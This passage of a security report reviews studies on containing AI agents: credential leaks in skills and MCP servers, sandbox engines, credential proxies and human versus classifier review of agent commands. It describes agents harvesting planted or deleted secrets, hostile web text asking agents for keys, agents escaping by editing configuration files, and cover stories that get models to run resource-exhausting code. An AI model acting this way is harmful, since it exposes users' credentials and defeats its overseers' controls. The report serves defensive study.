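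Next, they ran each of these skills with Claude Code in its own container. They supplied fake credentials with unique markers so they could trace any leak to the skill that caused it. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task with hostile text, such as a web page containing a request for the API key. A skill remained under suspicion if at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run showed signs of a leak, and 1,427 skills met this threshold.

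Three of the researchers then compared what each skill did with what its description promised. They cleared 907 skills that had only sent a credential to a service the skill openly used. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had leaks. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had about 5,200 skills with leaks.

The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues. Debug logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, or 73.5%. Developers often print a token while testing to check that it has arrived, then forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness adds printed output to the model's context, and anyone else who can talk to the same agent may be able to get the token by asking for it. One skill for Google's office programs printed both an access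 token and a refresh token.

In the tests, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exposed a credential through at least one channel while running. Chen and colleagues call these exploitable. Because the tests used fake credentials, they show that credentials could leak, but not whether a thief could have logged in with them. The other 54 skills had credentials written into their source code that did not surface when the skill ran. If those credentials still worked, they may have been the easiest to steal, because anyone could read them without running anything.

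According to the paper's breakdown, 283 of the 520 skills leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked only when the testers added hostile text, so the paper's description of the 466 skills as leaking during normal execution needs some qualification.

After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the source code. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository. Malicious code also spread through copying. One program appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

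The 3.1% figure is probably too low for SkillsMP, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could miss a secret that passed from one variable to another before it leaked. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI assistance in the development history of about 72% of the cases with credentials in the source code. They suggest that AI programming tools spread insecure habits. That may be true, but the figure needs a comparison with the rate among skills without such credentials, since developers may write most skills with AI help.

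### Leaks in MCP servers

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, examined the source code of 10,655 MCP servers without running them. They wrote a program that traces private data from where a server obtains it to where others might see it, such as a log, a web request or the server's answer to the agent. The program found a possible leak in 1,317 servers, or 12.4%.

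The researchers checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and found that 192 had been flagged correctly, by their definition. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but a check of flagged servers can't establish this, because a missed leak would be in a server the program hadn't flagged.

The 12.4% is not directly comparable with the 3.1% for skills, because Yan and colleagues count personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, as well as credentials. They also count code paths that may never run. In one of their examples, a server logs a bearer token only when debug logging is on.

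Their definition even includes a key that a server sends to the service the key is for. In another of their examples, a server puts its Brave search key in the header of its requests, which looks like the key's ordinary use. Chen and colleagues would probably have cleared it. Such cases have little effect on the total, though, because only 43 servers matched the rule that covers them.

Logging is again the main problem, with 1,110 of the 1,317 servers matching the rule for credentials in logs or printed output. At most 53 servers matched the two rules for private data that reaches a web request or a tool's answer. The study therefore gives strong evidence of careless logging but much weaker evidence for its broader warning that secrets pass unnoticed from local servers to remote models.

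A local log can still become a path to the model if the agent opens it to investigate an error.

Developers also keep keys in MCP configuration files, which tell an agent how to start or reach its servers. Yan and colleagues treat these files as sensitive. Biometric Update reports that Google has seen credential thieves also search the configuration files of AI development tools. On one server thieves had left open, Google found more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services.

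### Exposed, exploitable and stolen

Suppose a script writes the retailer's drive token to a log in a folder that 50 employees can open. The token is exposed from that moment. It is exploitable only if it still works and someone who shouldn't have it can reach the log. It is stolen once such a person copies it. If the token expires after an hour and nobody opens the log until the next day, a count of exposed secrets would include it, but counts of exploitable or stolen secrets would not.

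The published figures fall at different points along this path, and they also count different things.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1,317 MCP servers | Code with a possible path to a log or an outside party | Whether the code runs and who can read the result |
| Chen and colleagues | 520 skills | Skills with a confirmed leak, including credentials in source code | Whether anyone found the leak |
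| Chen and colleagues | 466 skills | Skills that exposed a credential when the researchers ran them | Whether real credentials would have worked |
| PyPI | Over 119,000 downloads | Opportunities for the LiteLLM malware to run | How many machines held secrets |
| The Hacker News | Over 700 organizations | Drift customers the thief may have reached | How many lost data |
| Datadog Security Labs | Over 2,000 secrets | Secrets that the Nx malware took and published | How many of them somebody used |

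The chance that a person who installs a skill loses a key can therefore differ from 3.1%, because it also depends on which skills people install, who can see the output and whether anyone is looking.

More thieves are probably looking for exposed secrets now that agents can do the searching. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an ARTEX agent access to it, but no specialized search tool. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when instructed only to do a general security review. The model then refused to use the credentials, but the agents in Microsoft's and Amazon's reports did use the secrets they found.

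### Keeping secrets out of output

Debug logging is the most common fault in both studies, and it is easy to fix. A script can report that a token is present without printing it, and a server can log the names of a request's headers without their contents. Of the 437 careless skills, 352 (about 80%) had at least one leak through printed or logged output, so these changes would improve most of them.

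Chen and colleagues also want the harness to remove recognizable credentials from a program's output before the model receives it. This covers every skill, including those whose developers never fix them. It works best against accidental leaks, because a malicious skill can change the form of a key before printing it, as Unit 42's attacker did, or send it over the network without printing anything.

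Removing print statements doesn't help when the agent opens a file of secrets unprompted. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a programming assistant that leaked production passwords in ten sessions by reading entire configuration files. A filter in the harness might have caught those passwords, but denying the agent access to them would have been more reliable.

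### Checking before publication and installation

Chen and colleagues recommend that every skill pass a scan for secrets before publication. An ordinary scanner looks for text that resembles a key, so it can find credentials in source code, a problem in 107 of the 520 skills. It can't detect code that prints a token, because the token exists only on the user's machine. By the researchers' count, 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of written instructions and code, which a scan of the code alone would miss.

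A marketplace could catch more bad skills by running each new one with marked fake credentials, as the study did. This takes more computing and still needs human judgment. Reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 skills that looked suspicious in the tests, so a marketplace that automatically blocked every suspicious skill would reject more good ones than bad.

To protect against malicious updates, PyPI recommends setting installation tools to ignore any version published in the last few days, such as the last three. The malicious versions of Nx were available for about four hours, those of LiteLLM for about two and a half, and those of telnyx for less than four, so a three-day delay would have avoided all of them. It would also hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises users to let those through separately. The delay works only if somebody else examines new versions in the meantime.

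PyPI also recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package a project uses. The project then keeps installing the same files until a developer deliberately updates the lock file.

### Revoking instead of deleting

Deleting a key from public code, as developers often do when they find one, does not stop the key from working. After the Nx thefts, GitHub took down the repositories of stolen secrets within hours, but many of the GitHub tokens in them still worked, and the next day somebody used them to publish thousands of private repositories. GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets were no longer public but were still valid, and thought it highly likely that their owners did not know about the leak.

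Deleting a secret also doesn't remove its copies. In GitGuardian's ARTEX test, the agent recovered an AWS key from the project's history, although the key had been deleted in the next change after it was added. Forks of leaky skills have the same problem, because nobody can force their owners to clean them. Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project or a whole account would not make them safe, and told them to replace their secrets first.

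Revoking a key makes every copy useless, but any program using the key stops working until it gets a new one. In routine maintenance, the owner can issue the new key before revoking the old one. When a key has been stolen, it is usually better to revoke it at once and accept the interruption.

Revocation can't bring back data a thief already copied, and that data may contain more secrets. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised Drift's customers to search their Salesforce records for keys and passwords and replace those too.

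PyPI's main argument for short-lived tokens is that owners can revoke only the tokens they know have leaked. Nx and LiteLLM both adopted Trusted Publishers, the system PyPI recommends, after their thefts. The registry gives an approved workflow a temporary token for each release, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one. An attacker who takes control of the workflow while it runs could still request a token. Nx now also requires a person to approve every release.

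## Tests of containment measures

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where containment was missing or failed. Fewer researchers have tested measures that are in place, and each test covers only one part of a system, such as the kernel boundary or the proxy that holds the keys.

### Five sandbox products on one machine

*AI Code Sandboxes* separates the product a customer installs from its engine, the part that isolates the code. Three of the products use microVMs with different engines: Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, e2b uses Firecracker and microsandbox uses libkrun. gVisor is a userspace kernel, and daytona runs ordinary containers.

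The researchers installed all five products on one Linux machine with default settings and compared them on six points:

- how much of the host's kernel the sandbox exposes
- what code inside can learn about the host
- whether the owner can add further Linux protections
- which flaws the public record lists
- how quickly fixes reach users
- whether anyone publicly fuzzes the engine, which means feeding it masses of odd input to find flaws

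They assumed that one organization runs untrusted code on infrastructure it trusts. This assumption fits the retailer's own interpreter, but not a cloud service where rival customers share a host. They did not attempt any escapes. They refused to combine the six results into an overall ranking, because a company that mainly fears an escape would weigh them differently from one that struggles to install updates.

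| Product | Kinds of host system call under heavy load | Risky kernel features within reach, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 checks | Engine updates in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 8 | 12 | 1 | None for at least 471 days |
| e2b | 13 | 7 | 0 | None for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox | 25 | 11 | 0 | Every one to three months |
| gVisor | 41 | 5 | 2 | Continuous |
| daytona | 62 | 11 | 10 | Current, through Docker |

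The researchers first counted the kinds of system call that each sandbox's software made to the host over 100 runs of a Python script. The script loaded two common data libraries, much as the retailer's plotting code would. In a microVM, the guest's own kernel handles most of Python's system calls, so the virtual machine monitor needs little from the host. Daytona has no second kernel, so Python's system calls go straight to the host.

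The second count is the number of kernel features that code inside the sandbox can reach, out of 14 the researchers chose because attackers have used them to gain higher privileges or escape from containers. A microVM contains a real Linux kernel, which normally offers most of these features, while gVisor's substitute kernel leaves several out. Arrakis can therefore make the fewest kinds of host call and still expose the most features to code in the sandbox.

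Equal scores on the second count can also mean different things, because code that reaches a risky feature in daytona has reached the host's kernel, while in microsandbox it has usually reached only the guest's kernel.

More worryingly, arrakis's default image lets ordinary code open KVM, the part of Linux in which Yibelo found the escape from Vercel's sandbox. The researchers confirmed that KVM responded but did not start a second virtual machine inside the first. Removing this access would bring arrakis down to 11, the same as microsandbox and daytona.

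The configuration of the guest kernel may explain e2b's score of 7 better than Firecracker's filter does. The paper attributes the score to the filter, which permits only 55 kinds of system call, the tightest limit in the comparison, but the filter restricts the monitor on the host, not the guest.

Neither count measures how many flaws remain in the code an attacker can reach. Firecracker had two published flaws in the two years to May 2026, and both could let an attacker affect the host despite the tight filter. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Libkrun had none, but that may only be because few people have looked, since it had no public fuzzing and no published outside study.

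Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzing program for the component that handles virtual disks, but their automated checks only confirmed that the program compiled. A serious flaw in that component went unnoticed until an outside researcher found it by hand.

SandboxEscapeBench gives agents containers with known kinds of weakness. Rashidi reports that leading models could find and exploit these weaknesses.

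### When the product lags behind its engine

Engine developers nearly always released a fix by the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's users had the fixes for its four most recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the public records of those flaws appeared. Long delays came from products that kept shipping an old version of their engine.

*AI Code Sandboxes* found that arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 4, 2025, while the engine's developers released 12 newer versions. Arrakis users therefore lacked the fix for the virtual-disk flaw, which could lead to a full escape, and had gone at least 90 days without a fix for another serious flaw. Self-hosted e2b with default settings had gone at least 44 days without the fix for CVE-2026-5747, the Firecracker flaw in INCIBE's database. Outsiders can't tell which version e2b's cloud service runs.

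Daytona, which has the weakest kind of isolation of the five, had every relevant fix because its normal installation gets the container engine from Docker.

Once a flaw is announced, attackers can study the fix and look for products that lack it. A customer may therefore be safer with a current version of a weaker engine than with an old version of a stronger one. This doesn't make daytona the safest choice, because it runs containers in privileged mode, which turns off several Linux protections. Customers also cannot add five of the seven protections in the comparison without changing its source code.

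These delays are as of May 2026 and may have changed since. Daytona moved its code to private repositories in June 2026, according to *SideKernel*, so the comparison is harder to repeat. Customers can still ask a vendor which engine version it runs and how soon it installs security fixes.

### A vault that keeps the secret from the agent

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a credential proxy called Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores each secret in a connector, a record that also names the web address the secret is for. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier, and the platform adds the secret outside the code's process.

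Two experiments were run on September 27, 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, an online source of economic data. The safe result for each check was written down in advance.

The team first had to show that the vault could log in, because a sandbox with no network connection would also keep a secret from leaking. The code requested the current user's details from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned them.

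The team then searched for the secret where an attacker would look. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything resembling a credential, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. The code also sent requests to three websites that repeat whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. OpenAI's service rejected the code's requests because they carried no key, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there. Requests to the metadata services of AWS and Google got no answer within six seconds.

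All 16 security checks gave the expected result. However, the FRED connector did not work because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. The mistake exposed nothing, but it stopped the agent from doing its job.

Everyone on the team works for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they chose the checks themselves. They call the study small and do not present it as a certification. They did report that one connector failed, and the checks are simple enough for a customer to repeat.

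More importantly, the tests did not cover a website that redirects the request elsewhere, an approved service that an attacker has taken over, or the theft of a refresh token. They also never changed a connector's destination between requests, so they could have missed the flaw in Docker Sandboxes, whose proxy sent keys to unapproved addresses.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. Although the team based these scores on judgment rather than measurement, the small drop for the connector makes sense because a proxy doesn't narrow a token's permissions. The team suggests running an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault, which would measure what attackers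 can still do.

### Code that exhausts the interpreter

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether models would write and run code that uses up processor time, memory or disk space in the interpreters that OpenAI and Google host for customers. Of the 1,260 prompts, 60 asked for such code directly. The other 1,200 paired 60 further requests with 20 cover stories, such as a need to calibrate a company's servers.

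The seven models rarely refused, with rates ranging from 0.5% of prompts for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini. But o4-mini also completed the most tasks, 70.2%, so it was not the most cautious model overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.8%, and another 65.1% ran out of time, partly because Google stops code after 30 seconds. The time limit probably did more than the model's judgment to prevent it from completing those tasks.

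Chua concludes that the cover stories weakened the models' defences, but the results vary by model. With o4-mini, 70.7% of the disguised requests succeeded, compared with 60.0% of the direct ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the disguised requests succeeded less often than the direct ones (16.0% compared with 25.0%).

A completed task did not necessarily cause harm. One prompt asked for a million small data tables and a report of the memory used, which a programmer might reasonably request. The interpreters had memory limits of one or two gigabytes, so a program could finish without affecting anyone else. GPT-4.1 classified all the outcomes, including its own.

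Chua did not test for stolen files or credentials, unsafe mounts, or sandbox escapes. The study also left out interpreters that customers run themselves, like the retailer's. It supports Unit 42's advice to cap processor time and memory, since the models did not reliably refuse, but it does not show whether the spreadsheet is safe. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

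### What isolation costs in speed and effort

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a new container for each one makes the user wait. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter sandbox for Linux that runs each command as an ordinary process with restrictions. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders the command may read, and can check them quickly. A supervising program makes the decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it contacts.

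Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup. A simple command took about 6 milliseconds in total with Sandlock and 44 times as long with Docker, roughly a quarter of a second. An agent that ran 30 such commands a minute would spend about eight seconds of each minute waiting if every command started a new Docker container, and about 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. Keeping one container open would avoid most of Docker's delay, but a file or background process from one command could then affect the next, as in Park's attack on ChatGPT's interpreter.

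Programs also ran at nearly full speed once they had started. The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of full speed. Network messages that the supervisor had to check took 55 microseconds per round trip instead of 20. Users wouldn't notice the delay, because a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

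Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its rules, and it passed them all. For example, it blocked reading and writing outside the permitted folders and refused a connection to an unlisted address. In another check, one stage of a task could read a private folder while the next stage could not. An owner could use this to avoid the lethal trifecta by keeping private data, untrusted text and network access in separate stages. But Sandlock doesn't inspect what one stage passes to the next, so the results can still include a secret.

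The ten checks tested the rules in ordinary use, without an attacker trying to get around them. Sandlock also shares the host's kernel, and its developers exclude kernel flaws from the threats it is meant to stop. They recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine. For the retailer's own interpreter, Sandlock could be a reasonable compromise if the alternative is no sandbox.

The microVM sandbox *SideKernel* has no published startup times or overhead figures. Its developer instead studied how much effort it takes to use a sandbox, starting with a survey. Of 68 people who used programming agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about having to set everything up again, eight about network connections, and seven about sharing files. The true rate of sandbox use is probably lower, since a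 third of the respondents worked in security.

The developer then checked whether five sandboxes for Apple computers had built-in features for these problems. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of 23, and the other three had 12. The developer chose and ran the tests, which favours SideKernel, though the criteria were fixed in advance. A pass means only that a feature exists, not that it is secure.

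SideKernel automatically mounts the current folder with write access, which is convenient but risky. Users can cut off the internet with one command, but the agent can still reach Anthropic's servers because Claude needs them. PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork through those same servers. SideKernel keeps Claude's login in a credential proxy outside the sandbox, though the login is briefly inside the sandbox if the user first logs in from there. It has no such store for the user's other keys.

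### How well people review an agent's actions

The simplest way to contain an agent is to have it ask for approval before it acts. NVIDIA's red team warns that users become habituated to frequent requests and approve risky actions without reading them.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, compared with about 93% in the company's earlier report. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is to show people dangerous commands and count how many they stop.

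Anthropic tested how well humans and an automated classifier catch dangerous commands, according to the vendor blog Hyrax. The human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier caught 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse as the session went on.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most of its subscription plans. It says automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company benefits from this change because agents that interrupt less can do more work, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is still large enough to take seriously. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, and one may be enough to leak a key. The catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked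 everything would score 100%.

Sandboxing is another way to reduce permission requests, because the agent can work freely within set limits and asks only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in internal testing.

That figure measures convenience. It doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or whether the requests it removed were the dangerous ones. Removing all restrictions would cut requests by 100%. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the command-line tool, as Codex's does.

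Fewer requests might make people more attentive. Testers blocked only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. If the sandbox cut a session's requests from 100 to 16, the user would never reach that point. But even early in a session, testers let about five in six dangerous commands through, so the sandbox's limits have to hold without the user's help.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The retailer might therefore get more from asking an employee to approve where a finished chart is sent than from asking them to approve every command used to draw it.

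Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A user who tires of this may turn the sandbox off or give it much wider access.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

Based on its own experience with attacks, NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for agents and recommends six more. The table compares this list with the published tests.

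| Control | NVIDIA's advice | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Limit network egress to known destinations | Required | Wang and Zheng saw Sandlock refuse an unlisted address. Gebala found that outside name lookups failed in AgentCore's repaired Sandbox mode. |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Required | Sandlock blocked it in a simple check. |
| Block writing to configuration files anywhere | Required | None of these tests covered it. |
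| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Sandlock blocked it in a simple check. |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | None of these tests covered it. |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | *AI Code Sandboxes* measured what each kernel boundary exposes, without trying to break it. |
| Ask the user about each exception | Recommended | Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. |
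| Inject secrets from outside the sandbox | Recommended | Kenney and colleagues found no leak in 16 checks of one product. |
| Clear out old sandboxes | Recommended | None of these tests covered it. |

Controls that haven't been tested may still be useful. The reports by Pillar and Cymulate give strong reasons to protect configuration files, since agents repeatedly escaped by changing them. NVIDIA wants agents to be blocked from changing these files even with the user's approval, so that only the user can edit them, by hand. This rule would be a good one to test because researchers could count how many of the known kinds of configuration file each product protects.

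The three controls that NVIDIA requires mainly stop an attacker from taking over the machine or sending data out over the network. They would not have prevented Unit 42's first theft, in which the data left through the assistant's reply. Controls that keep files and secrets out of the agent's reach would have prevented it, but NVIDIA only recommends them. If an agent answers people who shouldn't see everything it can read, its owner should treat those controls as required.

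NVIDIA wants the user to approve every exception separately and rejects letting one approval cover all later uses. This advice can be reconciled with the warning about habituation if exceptions are rare, which depends on setting the ordinary limits well. NVIDIA also suggests company-wide prohibitions that no employee can override, so that a tired user can't approve access to the most sensitive files.

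NVIDIA expects operating system restrictions to make lists of forbidden commands mostly unnecessary. ShellSieve, a study Rashidi describes, supports this view. It collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of bypass.

Rashidi also found that none of the survey's 11 papers on isolation or access control compared the two approaches on a shared test. Nobody can therefore tell from these papers whether a company with limited time should first strengthen the sandbox or narrow the agent's permissions, or how much it would gain from doing both.

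### Settings that belong to the customer

Most of these tests examine a product with its default settings or with rules the testers wrote. The containment of a real agent also depends on which folders its owner mounts, what its cloud role permits and which destinations its allowlist includes. *AI Code Sandboxes* leaves the handling of secrets, egress controls and detailed configuration to later work.

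A sandbox can't protect login keys in a mounted home directory, however few kernel features it exposes. According to Anthropic's documentation, no kind of sandbox makes up for open network access or a writable project folder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs after failures at trust boundaries and along outbound paths it had allowed.

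The retailer can test its settings with the method Chen and colleagues used on skills. It could place marked fake keys in the home directory, in the harness's environment variables and in a folder that the agent should not see, then run a script in the interpreter that looks for them. The script should also try to reach the metadata service, look up an external domain name, and send a harmless file to an account the retailer controls on each permitted service. A separate test should check whether the role can open storage that the task doesn't need.

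These checks don't require a kernel attack or the model's cooperation. They can't prove that the agent is safe, because the script tests only the paths its author thought of. Someone should rerun it after every change to a mount, role or allowlist, since an earlier pass applies only to the old settings.
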